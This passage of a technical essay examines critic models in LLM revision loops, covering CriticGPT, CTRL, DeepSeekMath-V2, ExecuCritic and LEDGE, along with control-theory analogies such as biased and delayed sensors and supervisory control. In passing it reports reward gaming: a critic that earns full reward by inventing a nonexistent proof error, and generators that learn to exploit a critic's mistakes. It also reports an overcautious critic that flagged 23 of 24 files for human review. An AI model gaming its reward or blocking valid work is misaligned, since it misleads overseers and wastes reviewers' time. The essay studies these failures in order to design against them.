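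Training on planted bugs also biases the critic towards the kinds of mistake that people think to plant. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Comments from an early critic did not significantly help raters pick which of two competition programs passed its tests.

### What a false alarm costs

OpenAI later built a code reviewer into Codex, its coding agent, and deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as

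*P* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *P*) × *F*

where *P* is the probability that the comment is right, *S* is the cost that a real catch saves, *V* is the cost of checking the comment, and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose a real catch saves an hour, checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if *P* is above 21%.

A critic's complaints need to be right more often in an automatic revision loop. In the shop, nobody checks a complaint before the reviser acts on it, so *V* is zero. But ruining a correct reply does about as much harm as sending a wrong one, so *F* equals *S*. A complaint is then worth acting on only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Both critics in the table above fall well short of that and would do more harm than good with a reviser that always followed them.

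Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. This rate is a rough measure of precision, since authors can ignore good comments or follow bad ones, and it doesn't measure recall. The reviewer caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms when it could access the whole repository and run code, and dedicated training helped further.

Trębacz and colleagues keep this reviewer separate from the automated checks they use to train code generators. Those checks can be over-sensitive because no developer has to read their output. But a generator that learns to satisfy them too well may start to write overly cautious code.

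### Rewarding the critic for a successful revision

Human ratings are expensive, and a critique that people like may not help the reviser. If a validator can check the final output, the critic's reward can depend on whether the revision passes. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method, which they call CTRL, to train a critic on 18,820 programming problems.

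The critic first learns from example critiques whose writer, another language model, had seen the test results. Reinforcement learning follows. For each draft program, the critic writes a group of critiques, a fixed generator revises the draft once for each critique, and a test suite runs on every revision. A critique earns 1 if its revision passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares each critique with the others in its group:

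*advantage* = (*reward* − *group average*) / *group standard deviation*

If one of four critiques leads to a working program, that critique gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each, so the critic becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful one. The reward also discourages inventing faults in correct programs, because the critic earns 1 if it leaves a working program alone and 0 if its critique leads the reviser to break it.

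On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, only 7.88% of the generator's first drafts passed. One round of revision gave these results:

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% |
| After learning from examples | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% |

Xie and colleagues report repairs and breakages as shares of all programs. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give repairs as a share of wrong drafts and breakages as a share of correct drafts. Even with the final critic's feedback, the reviser broke about one correct program in nine. Because so few drafts were correct, these breakages had little effect on the overall pass rate, which rose to 15.15% after three rounds.

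False complaints mattered more on MBPP+, an easier set where 78% of drafts already passed. With GPT-4o as an untrained critic, the reviser repaired 3.8% of all programs and broke 4.2%, which slightly lowered the pass rate. With the trained critic, it repaired 2.4% and broke 1.4%.

Reinforcement learning improved the critic's verdicts much less. The critic's average F1 score for judging programs right or wrong rose from 61.2 to 68.6 when it learned from examples, and then only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found the same weakness when they trained critics on arithmetic word problems. When the reward depended only on whether the revised answer was correct, the critic became too cautious. The reviser broke fewer correct answers but did not repair many more wrong ones. They then gave a reward of 1 for a repair and only 0.2 for keeping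 a correct answer correct. The reviser made more repairs, but the critic became too aggressive and did not stop it from breaking correct answers. Under each reward, the critic's verdicts improved on one kind of draft, correct or wrong, and got worse on the other.

Xi and colleagues first train the critic to judge drafts. In the first stage, it is rewarded only for judging the draft correctly. In the second, it is also rewarded when the revision is correct. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. *ReCrit* (2026) also trains on the change between the answers before and after criticism, and treats a correct answer that turns wrong as a distinct failure.

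### Tying the critic to test results

A critic can also help train the generator, but the generator may then learn to exploit the critic's mistakes. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains the two together and limits the critic's influence to cases where it agrees with the tests.

For each task, the generator writes eight programs and a test suite runs on all of them. The critic writes a short critique of each program and estimates the probability that it passes. Training rewards the critic for correct verdicts, for scoring passing programs above failing ones, and for naming the type of failure that the test run revealed, such as a timeout or a wrong import. The generator learns from

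*Ã* = *A* + 0.5 × *ρ* × *S*

Here *A* measures how a program did in the tests compared with the rest of its group, *S* is the same comparison using the critic's scores, and *ρ* is the rank correlation between those scores and the test results within the group. When the critic ranks the eight programs much as the tests do, *ρ* is close to 1 and the scores add detail to the pass-or-fail results. When the scores are unrelated to the results, *ρ* is near zero and the generator learns from the tests alone. If all eight programs fail, the correlation can't be computed, so the critic adds little on the hardest tasks, where pass-or-fail results are least informative.

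With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, the average pass rate over six sets of programming problems was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for similar training without a critic and 41.2% for a system whose critic was only prompted. Fixing *ρ* at 1, so that the generator always trusted the critic, lowered the pass rate to 46.0%. Allowing only one round after deployment instead of three lowered it to 46.9%, so part of the gain came from retries.

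Cao and He also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the critic's stated probability that a program passes and how often programs pass. It was 0.213 for the prompted critic, which often gave plausible but wrong programs too high a probability, and 0.061 for the trained one. Given one passing and one failing program, the trained critic would still rate the failing one higher about 27% of the time.

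This method needs a test suite for every training task, so it could not teach the shop's critic to spot an unauthorized promise.

### Checking whether the complaints are real

Mathematical proofs in ordinary language don't come with a test suite either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started with proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a critic to list the problems in each proof and predict its score. The reward was

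*R*<sub>score</sub> = 1 − |*predicted score* − *expert score*|

Rewarding a critic for predicting the correct score leaves a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because of a mistake in line 7. A critic that reports a nonexistent mistake in line 3 and predicts 0 still gets the full reward, but a reviser that followed its critique would rewrite a sound step and leave the real error in place.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and scores whether the complaints are real and justify the predicted score. They trained it on critiques that mathematicians had rated. The critic's reward then became a product:

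*R* = *R*<sub>format</sub> × *R*<sub>score</sub> × *R*<sub>meta</sub>

The first factor only checks that the critique follows the required layout. If the second model gives the imaginary mistake a 0, the whole reward is 0, even though the predicted score was right.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model that measured this improvement also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from the critic learning to write critiques that model rates highly.

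Confirming a reported error is easier than finding it, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. The critic examines each proof many times, and the second model checks every reported problem several times and takes a majority vote. If the second model confirms enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no attempt finds a confirmed problem, the proof is labeled correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks showed good agreement with experts. The procedure fails when every attempt misses an error, because the proof is then labeled correct and the next critic learns to accept the same error.

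### Noticing a fault and naming it

The loophole in the proof scores exists because noticing that something is wrong and saying what is wrong are separate skills. *LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) measured the two skills separately for critics of generated images. It used a benchmark with prompts such as "four handbags", where a detection program counts the objects in each image and checks their colors and positions. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator, made 2,212 images, and 1,324 of them failed these checks. The critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, could keep an image, write an instruction for an editing model, or refer the image for review.

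Without training, this critic separated correct images from failed ones well, keeping 88.9% of the correct images and only 12.4% of the failed ones. But it identified both the right kind of error and the right object in only 39.4% of the failures. For images with too few objects, it gave the editor 84 instructions to remove objects and 33 to add them.

The critic noticed failures but diagnosed them poorly, which lost most of the benefit of noticing them. Telling the editor to make every image match its prompt repaired 246 failures, while the critic's instructions repaired 226. But the fixed instruction also broke 63 correct images, compared with 23 for the critic, so the critic helped mainly by leaving correct images alone.

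Agarwal and colleagues then trained the critic on correct edit instructions, which a program compiled from the prompts' requirements and the detector's reports. Before training, they asked the critic to list every required edit in a fixed format. It got the whole list right for 33.3% of failed images and proposed editing 22.0% of correct ones. Training raised the first figure to 70.8% and lowered the second to 6.5%. The benchmark score was 42.2% for the original images, 50.9% with the untrained critic, and 59.4% with the trained critic.

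The real gain is probably smaller than measured, because the same detector supplied the training labels and scored the results. In a sample of 40 repairs per critic, a human annotator confirmed 60% of the trained critic's repairs and 80% of the untrained critic's. Adjusting for these rates cuts the trained critic's advantage, measured over all images, from 9.0 points to 3.4. The editor also limited repairs, because it failed to fix 61% of the failed images even with correct instructions.

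A model can also be better at naming faults than at judging whether there are any. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers only to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

An experiment with physics simulations produced a critic with the opposite profile to the image critic. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, built a system that turns a written request into input files for a simulator of underground carbon dioxide storage. Validators check the files, and the team considered adding a critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to catch what they miss. They tested it on 12 matched pairs of input files. One file in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted an explicit requirement that the validators did not cover.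 The team set three conditions in advance:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Find at least 10 of 12 contradictions | 12 found |
| Approve at least 11 of 12 valid files without edits or human review | 1 approved |
| Change nothing in valid files, and nothing outside the defect in the others | One correction also changed an unrelated output setting |

The critic identified every contradiction correctly, which the image critic could not do, but it was useless as a gate because it also sent the other 11 valid files to a person, flagging 23 of the 24 files. Sending every file for review would have stopped just as many errors, although the reviewer would have had to find them unaided. The critic was also a weak reviser, since only 7 of its 12 corrections, including the one with the unrelated change, passed the validators. Taverniers and colleagues therefore left it out of their main results.

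With only 12 valid files, the true approval rate is uncertain, but the entire 95% confidence interval, from 1.5% to 35.4%, is far below the required level. The critic left the valid files unchanged, so its errors wasted only the reviewers' time, but that would add up quickly in regular use. If 5 of every 100 files were defective, a critic with these error rates would send about 92 to an expert, and 87 of those would be valid.

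## Is a revision loop a feedback controller?

Control engineers have worked for decades with sensors that miss faults or report false ones, and several recent papers use their ideas to describe revision loops. The usual example of feedback control is a thermostat set to 20 °C. A thermometer measures the room's temperature, the heating supplies more or less heat depending on how far the reading is from 20, and the thermometer measures again. The thermostat needs no information about the insulation or the weather, because their effect on the room's temperature will appear in the next reading.

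In engineering terms, the room is the *plant*, the thing under control. The thermometer is the *sensor*, the part that decides how much heat to supply is the *controller*, and 20 °C is the *setpoint*. Norbert Wiener made feedback the central idea of cybernetics in 1948, and Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, trace its influence from early robots to language models. They describe training from human feedback as a control loop, with the model as the system and people's ratings as the signal. A revision loop fits the same pattern:

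| Control engineering | Thermostat | Revision loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | The room | The generator |
| Output | Room temperature | The current draft |
| Setpoint | 20 °C | An acceptable text |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The critic |
| Control input | Heat | The revision request |
| Disturbance | An open window | The generator's mistakes |

### CyberCorrect, a loop built on this mapping

The fullest version of the mapping comes from Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, who built a self-critique system for reasoning problems. One model, GPT-4, writes the answer, estimates the error and makes the revision. The estimate combines three signals:

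1. The model solves the problem five times. *D* is the share of solutions that disagree with the majority answer.
2. It rates its confidence in each step. *U* is its doubt about the least certain step, from 0 to 1.
3. It checks whether each step follows from the one before. *V* is 1 if any step fails this check and 0 otherwise.

The estimated severity of the error is

*s* = 0.4 × *D* + 0.35 × *U* + 0.25 × *V*

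In one example, a store takes 20% off a price and then another 15% off the reduced price. GPT-4 adds the two and answers 35%. Three of the five solutions agree, so *D* is 0.4. Its confidence in the weakest step is 35 out of 100, so *U* is 0.65, and a step fails the logic check, so *V* is 1. That gives *s* = 0.64, which is above the error threshold of 0.3. The controller therefore writes an instruction suited to the type of error, in this case explaining that the second discount applies to the reduced price. The model then gets the right answer, 32%. If *s* had been above 0.7, the controller would have asked the model to rewrite everything from the faulty step onwards.

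After each revision, the system measures *s* again and applies these rules:

- If *s* has changed by less than 0.05, the loop has converged, and the system returns the new version.
- If the answer has changed and then changed back, the system returns whichever version had the lowest *s*.
- If *s* has risen by more than 0.1, the system restores the previous version.
- The loop ends after three revisions in any case.

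On 440 problems that the team constructed for the test, CyberCorrect raised accuracy from 58.4% without correction to 79.8%. The best competing method, Chain-of-Verification, reached 73.6%. Wu and colleagues call a correction that makes the answer worse "overshoot". It occurred on 8.2% of problems with CyberCorrect and 13.9% with Chain-of-Verification. When CyberCorrect ran without the rule that restores the previous version, overshoot rose to 15.6%. CyberCorrect also made more model calls, 14.7 per problem against 6.2 for Chain-of-Verification. On 500 problems from the public MATH dataset, its lead in accuracy was smaller, 59.6% to 56.4%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these scores are a poor guide to how much the method would help a current one.

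A bigger problem is that the overshoot figures depend on *s*, the model's own estimate of severity. If GPT-4 replaces a correct answer with a wrong one that it is more confident about, *s* falls and the correction doesn't count as overshoot. On a sample of 100 problems, *s* correlated with people's ratings of severity at 0.71, so it is informative but can easily be wrong about a particular answer.

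The test for convergence has the same weakness. It checks whether *s* has stopped changing, not whether *s* is low, so an answer that scores 0.6 twice in a row counts as converged. A wrong answer can also have a low *s*. If all five solutions had agreed on 35%, with high confidence and no suspicious step, *s* would have been close to zero and the system would not have revised the wrong answer.

Text can also stop changing without becoming correct. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised the abstracts of machine-learning papers. The edits shrank roughly exponentially until the text barely changed, a state the paper calls a "model-preferred textual equilibrium". An abstract that misreported a result could reach this state with the error intact.

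### A biased sensor

A short calculation shows why a loop can settle in the wrong place. Let *y*(*t*) be the room temperature in round *t*, *r* the setpoint and *m*(*t*) the thermometer reading. A simple controller changes the temperature in proportion to the gap between the setpoint and the reading:

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *k* × (*r* − *m*(*t*))

The number *k* is the *gain*, the share of the measured gap that the controller tries to close in one round. Now suppose the thermometer always reads too high by *b* degrees, so that *m*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) + *b*. Substituting this gives

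*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *k* × (*r* − *b* − *y*(*t*))

The temperature stops changing when the bracket is zero, which happens at

*y* = *r* − *b*

The gain *k* affects how the room reaches its final temperature, but not what that temperature is. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *k*, so the loop settles for any gain between 0 and 2.

A heating controller has a setpoint of 20 °C, a gain of 0.5, and a thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high. If the room starts at 14 °C, it warms to 16, 17 and then 17.5 °C, and approaches 18 °C. At 18 °C the thermometer shows 20, so nothing inside the loop indicates a problem.

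Feedback corrects problems in the plant much better than errors in the sensor. If someone briefly opens a window and the room cools to 15 °C, the same loop brings it back to 18. If the window stays open and cools the room by *d* degrees every round, the room settles at *r* − *b* − *d*/*k*. A higher gain shrinks the error from the window, *d*/*k*, but doesn't change the error from the thermometer, *b*.

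Suppose the shop's critic uses a return period of 60 days when the correct period is 30. It accepts a draft that gives 60. If the draft gives 30, the critic rejects it and an obedient reviser changes the number to 60, so the loop ends at 60 whatever the first draft contained. This follows even without the equations, because a loop that stops only when the critic accepts a draft can release only drafts that the critic accepts, even when they contain errors.

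More rounds don't help, and neither does a better generator. Taking a vote across several critic calls helps if the critic's mistakes vary randomly between calls, because they partly cancel out, but it doesn't remove a mistake the critic makes every time. Limiting how much the reviser acts on each critique only slows the damage. That would explain why Kumar and colleagues found that acting on a single complaint per round reduced but didn't eliminate the harm from a critic that couldn't see the instruction.

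The calculation treats *b* as fixed, but *b* can grow if the critic's approvals affect what the generator writes later. Suppose the shop saves every accepted reply as an example for its bot. In the invented figures used earlier, the critic accepted 875 replies, 20 of them wrong, so about 2.3% of the saved examples would be wrong. If bad examples make the bot err more often, more wrong replies get past the critic and are saved as examples. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that learns from its own approved work. In the model, the share of bad examples settles at a higher level than the grader's leniency alone would produce. If bad examples influence the agent strongly enough, the share keeps rising until every example is bad. In an experiment on BIRD, a set of database questions, the share of bad examples matched the model's prediction.

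### A late sensor

A sensor can also be accurate but late. If the controller acts on a reading that is *δ* rounds old, the equation becomes

*y*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*) + *k* × (*r* − *m*(*t* − *δ*))

and the loop is stable only if the gain is positive and below 2 sin(π/(4*δ* + 2)):

| Rounds of delay | The gain must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.285 |

With an accurate thermometer, a delay of one round and a gain of 1, the controller is exactly at the stability limit. Suppose the room has been at 18 °C for two rounds. The controller adds 2 degrees, which brings the room to 20. Because of the delay, its next reading is still 18, so it adds another 2. The temperature goes 18, 20, 22, 22, 20, 18 and then repeats this cycle forever. A higher gain would make the swings grow, and a lower one would make them die out.

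An ordinary revision loop doesn't have this problem, however slow the critic is, because the reviser waits for a critique of the current draft. Delay matters when agents keep working while a critic checks an earlier version. For example, if a critic asks for a missing safety warning after another agent has already added one, the draft may end up with two.

Itkin (2026) derives these limits in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* for a group of agents that adjust their answers to one another while a verifier pulls them towards the truth. An agent that keeps repeating a false claim acts like the open window, so even a stable group can settle on a wrong answer. Stronger verification shrinks this error, but delay limits how strong the verification can be. With a delay of two rounds, the gain must stay below 0.618, so a constant push of *d* in the simple loop leaves an error of more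 than 1.6 × *d*.

To test the arithmetic with language models, Itkin had six models estimate eight quantities. A program that knew the correct values calculated a correction for each agent, with a gain of 0.5, and Itkin prompted the agents to follow it. A loop with this gain is stable without delay and unstable with a delay of five rounds. With the delay, the average estimate swung above and below the true value in 96% to 100% of runs for five of the models, and in 58% for the sixth. Without the delay, this happened in at most 4% of runs.

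The experiment shows that language models can pass on a delayed numerical correction accurately enough for the loop to oscillate. The program determined the size and direction of every correction, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary fact-checking works this way.

The original paper, from June 2026, concluded that the oscillation disappeared when agents answered factual questions with evidence. This was intuitively plausible, because an estimate can swing between too high and too low, but an answer to a factual question can't be more than correct.

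Itkin's September revision drops this conclusion. It includes an example in which the error never falls below zero, but a constant push still makes it cycle through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 1. It also adds a study of 400 factual questions that compares immediate verification with verification delayed by five rounds. The agents often declined to answer, which counts as neither right nor wrong, so the results are compatible with delay either increasing or reducing the fluctuation. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 59.8% to 61.2% on one dataset and from 78.1% to 79.1% on the other. Whether delay makes real fact-checking loops oscillate is still unknown.

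### A perfect sensor

If the sensor is neither biased nor late, any remaining failures come from the reviser. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* by replacing the critic with a validator. After each draft, the validator reported every requirement the text still failed to meet, and each model had up to eight revisions to meet all the requirements at once.

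The team tested 19 models on 480 cases of each of three kinds. *Exact-length* tasks set a word count and a few words or phrases that the text had to contain. *Lexical* tasks required certain words, sometimes in particular positions. *Compositional* tasks set the number of sentences, and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases solved for six of the models:

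| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

With eight attempts, the strongest models score close to the maximum on the test, so its title doesn't apply to them. They still need several of those attempts. On the exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's output met every requirement 5.2% of the time on the first draft, 32.4% after one revision, 63.0% after two and 96.0% after four. A loop that stops after one or two rounds, as many deployed loops do, would miss much of this improvement even with perfect feedback.

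Among the weaker models, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen3 14B, Llama solved 84.6% of the exact-length tasks and Qwen solved 15.8%, so Llama's advantage didn't come from better first drafts.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how strongly several models react to feedback. They asked the models to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by 1 to 50 words, then compared the requested change with the actual one. The ratio of actual to requested change corresponds to the gain *k*, which is 1 for a perfect response. Some models had a *dead zone*, a range of requests that produced almost no change. For requests between 10 words fewer and 20 words more, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten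 a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it.

In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, largely removed a dead zone for deletions. In Qwen3 8B, the share of edits that increased the error fell from 47.3% to 14.2% after instruction tuning, partly because the share that left the word count unchanged rose from 35.9% to 49.8%.

Even the tuned Llama model often overshot the target. It moved the word count in the right direction in 90.1% of edits and in the wrong direction in about 4%, yet the error grew in 21.1%. So in roughly 17% of edits, it must have made more than twice the requested change. That is a gain above 2, which makes the simple thermostat loop diverge. Llama still solved most exact-length tasks, probably because its gain varied between edits and the loop stopped at the first success.

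Most failed loops got stuck. The model exactly repeated an earlier draft in 84.8% of exact-length failures, 78.7% of lexical failures and 90.2% of compositional failures. About half of the exact-length and lexical failures, and 71% of the compositional ones, ended with the same draft three times in a row. Loops that had repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. In a follow-up with 144 failed cases, allowing up to 32 revisions solved only 12 of them.

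Removing the earlier conversation helped models stop repeating themselves more often than it helped them finish the task. In selected exact-length cases where a model had begun repeating itself, removing it raised the chance of a new next draft by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. Final success rose only from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

### Sensing the error or its cause

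In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby described an *error-controlled* regulator as one that gets its information only from the result of a disturbance. A thermostat, for example, reacts only after the room has cooled. Ashby concluded that the success of such a regulator "can at best be partial". The better it works, the less information it receives, since a room at a steady 20 °C gives no sign of the frost outside.

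A *cause-controlled* regulator senses the disturbance itself. For example, a heating system with an outdoor thermometer can add heat before the cold reaches the room. According to *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), such regulation can in principle be perfect.

Kumar and colleagues classify a critic that sees only the draft as error-controlled, and give this as the reason critics did so much worse without the source material. The comparison overstates what this critic can do. A thermostat has a setpoint, but a critic that hasn't been given the returns page has no correct return period to check the draft against, so it can't measure the error. Giving it the page supplies the setpoint, but the critic still acts only after the mistake has happened. Putting the returns page in the generator's prompt prevents the mistake, and is the closest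 equivalent of the outdoor thermometer.

Conant and Ashby also proved the theorem in their title, that the simplest of the most successful regulators must be a model of the system it regulates. Kumar and colleagues conclude from it that a critic must be able to distinguish situations that call for different verdicts, such as a 30-day policy and a 60-day one, but can ignore other differences. This advice is sensible, but the theorem offers limited support for it because "successful" here means making the outcome as predictable as possible. A faulty thermostat that always holds a room at 18 °C would be successful in this sense, even if 18 °C is the wrong temperature.

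The theory made poor numerical predictions. Kumar and colleagues tested 81 predictions, and only 32 met their thresholds, although 50 went in the expected direction. (Random guessing would get about 40 directions right if every prediction had two possible directions.) The predictions that held were mostly broad contrasts, such as critics doing better with the source than without it. None of the predictions that used information theory to estimate results for individual questions held. Four of them required rank correlations of 0.15 to 0.30, but the actual values were between −0.10 and 0.02.

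Ashby's theory also limits a regulator by how much information its reports can carry, but in the revision tests accuracy mattered more than detail. A score from 1 to 5 carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so in theory a more detailed report could help more. The critic's list of failed requirements raised the share of constraints met by only 1.3 points, less than a score alone did, because it wrongly included 60.5% of the requirements that the drafts had already met. The validator's list, which had almost no such errors, helped most. Kumar and colleagues therefore base their design advice on the measurements and use the theory mainly to decide what to measure.

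### Where the comparison breaks down

The equations for gain and delay apply only when the output, the setpoint and the measurement are numbers on the same scale. A word count meets this condition, since "12 words too long" has a size, a direction and a unit. Most critiques don't meet it, and the gain then has no clear meaning. For example, if a critic writes that a reply misstates the return period, the reviser can't correct half of the error this round and half the next.

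The direction of a critique isn't reliable either. The untrained image critic described earlier often produced instructions to remove objects from images that already had too few. In the thermostat equation, this is a negative gain, so each round moves the output further from the setpoint, as when a thermostat turns on the cooling in a cold room.

Text also has no single distance from the target. In the botched repair of the headphones reply, the reviser changed "60 days" to "30 days" but left the "Yes". This corrects the only wrong number, so the count of factual errors falls. But the customer would still post the headphones pointlessly, so the new reply's consequences are no better than the old one's. Several requirements mean several distances, and a revision can reduce one while increasing another. A combined score such as CyberCorrect's *s* hides this problem but doesn't solve it. Its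 value depends on the weights the designers chose, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 doesn't mean half the error has gone.

The plant also behaves differently. Heating a room changes little besides its temperature, but a reviser can change any part of a text while fixing another. Control theory can tolerate unwanted changes if they have a known maximum size. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) applies this idea to language models that help run physical systems such as robots and power grids. It treats a model's delay as an ordinary signal delay and its false statements as bad measurements that the system accepts. If the rest of the system is stable and the model's errors are limited in size, the system stays within a certain distance of its target. Even for these systems, Du and Chan call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem. For text, it isn't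 clear what a limit on the size of an error would mean, since adding the word "not" can reverse a policy.

A revision loop has one advantage over a thermostat because software can save every draft and restore an earlier one, while a thermostat can't bring back the temperature of an hour ago. This helps when the system can tell which draft was better, as a validator often can. If the decision depends on a biased critic, the system may restore the worse draft.

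Control methods are more promising when a loop produces a long series of numbers. *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026) uses a PID controller to decide when a system should edit its prompt. This standard industrial controller responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The feedback comes from a language model judge, so a consistent bias in the judge would still affect the result.

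For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues use control theory only as a "design vocabulary" and do not prove that their loop is stable. That seems about right, because the warning about a biased sensor applies to any loop that relies on its critic, but the limits on gain and delay apply only where the error is a number. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) counts how often a revision makes a wrong output right or a right output wrong, so it does not need to measure a distance.

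## Is a critic a supervisor in the control engineer's sense?

Supervisory control, another branch of control engineering, does not need numerical errors because it deals with steps such as "approved" and "sent". Engineers use the name for two theories. In one, the supervisor is a person who oversees automatic equipment, and in the other it is a mechanism that forbids certain steps.

### A person who oversees a machine

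*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. An autopilot, for example, holds an aircraft at a set altitude by continuously correcting small deviations. The pilot chooses the altitude, watches the instruments and takes over if something goes wrong.

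Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions, and a critic performs only some of them:

| Function | Pilot with an autopilot | Critic in a revision loop |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chooses the route and altitude | Seldom, because the developer writes the rubric |
| Programming | Enters them into the autopilot | Partly, by telling the reviser what to change |
| Monitoring | Watches the instruments | Yes, but only the text it receives |
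| Diagnosing | Works out why the aircraft is drifting | Yes, though often wrongly |
| Intervening | Takes the controls | Withholds approval, and in some designs rewrites the draft |
| Learning | Changes the procedure after a bad flight | Not between runs, unless a developer builds this in |

The lack of learning matters most in daily use. If the shop's bot kept offering 60 days, a human supervisor would soon look for the cause and find that the returns page was missing from the bot's prompt. An ordinary critic has no record of earlier calls, so it would keep rejecting the drafts one by one without detecting the pattern.

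In Sheridan's terms, the critic is part of the automatic equipment, and the supervisor is whoever writes the rubric and reads the difficult cases. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, makes this division explicit. Its reviewer models can comment on structure and citations and point out missing information, but they can't approve a paper's scientific validity or its release. If they disagree with the manuscript's owner, the owner's decision stands.

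### A prompt based on Sheridan's functions

Toxtli and Li (2026), in *Supervisory Control Theory for LLM Revision*, turned the scheme into a structured prompt for revising papers in response to peer reviews. They used papers from three machine-learning conference series and measured how closely each revision matched the one the paper's authors had made. The structured prompts produced closer matches than either a single revision or two rounds of self-refinement with the same reviews, with medium to large effects. But when a language model judged the quality of the revisions, all the methods scored practically the same.

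The structure therefore changed what the model revised without making the papers noticeably better. That could be useful to an author who wants a model to follow their priorities. It is weak evidence of whether the model catches mistakes, because neither measure counts errors removed or introduced. A revision that closely copies an author's own will also keep any errors the author left in.

Toxtli and Li credit the theory behind the prompt, but a detailed checklist with no connection to Sheridan might have worked equally well. A comparison with unstructured prompts can't rule this out.

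In a follow-up study, *Prompt-Level Supervisory Alignment for Anticipatory Manuscript Revision*, Li, Campos Hernandez and Toxtli (2026) scored 23,256 revision plans by how well they covered the concerns that reviewers raised in later rounds. Showing the model the first round of reviews improved coverage substantially. Telling it to anticipate future concerns added no practical benefit, and having several agents debate the plan reduced coverage. This fits the earlier evidence that a critic's source material matters more than its other settings.

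*AutoSupervision* (Li, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure closer to a critic's purpose. A model is given a reviewer's comment, the authors' response and the revised paper, and must decide whether the revision resolves the concern and find the passage that does so. A revision can pass this test even if it differs from the one the authors made.

### A mechanism that forbids steps

Ramadge and Wonham developed the other theory in the early 1980s for systems such as factories, where a machine starts work, finishes or breaks down. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) describes a plant that produces events spontaneously and a supervisor that observes them. The supervisor can disable some of the events that might come next, but it can't make any event happen. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) says the word "supervisor"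 was meant to distinguish this disabling agent from a "controller", which usually forces things to happen.

Suppose the shop handles refunds in three steps:

1. The bot asks a member of staff to approve a refund.
2. The member of staff approves or refuses it.
3. The bot either pays the refund or sends a refusal, which closes the case.

The rule is that the bot must never pay a refund without approval. Three definitions describe what a supervisor can do about it:

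- A *controllable event* is one that the supervisor can disable. Software can stop the bot from asking, paying or sending a refusal, so these events are controllable. The staff member's decision is not.
- A supervisor is *nonblocking* if every case can still reach an end. A supervisor that disabled everything the bot does would enforce the rule but leave every customer waiting, so it would be blocking.
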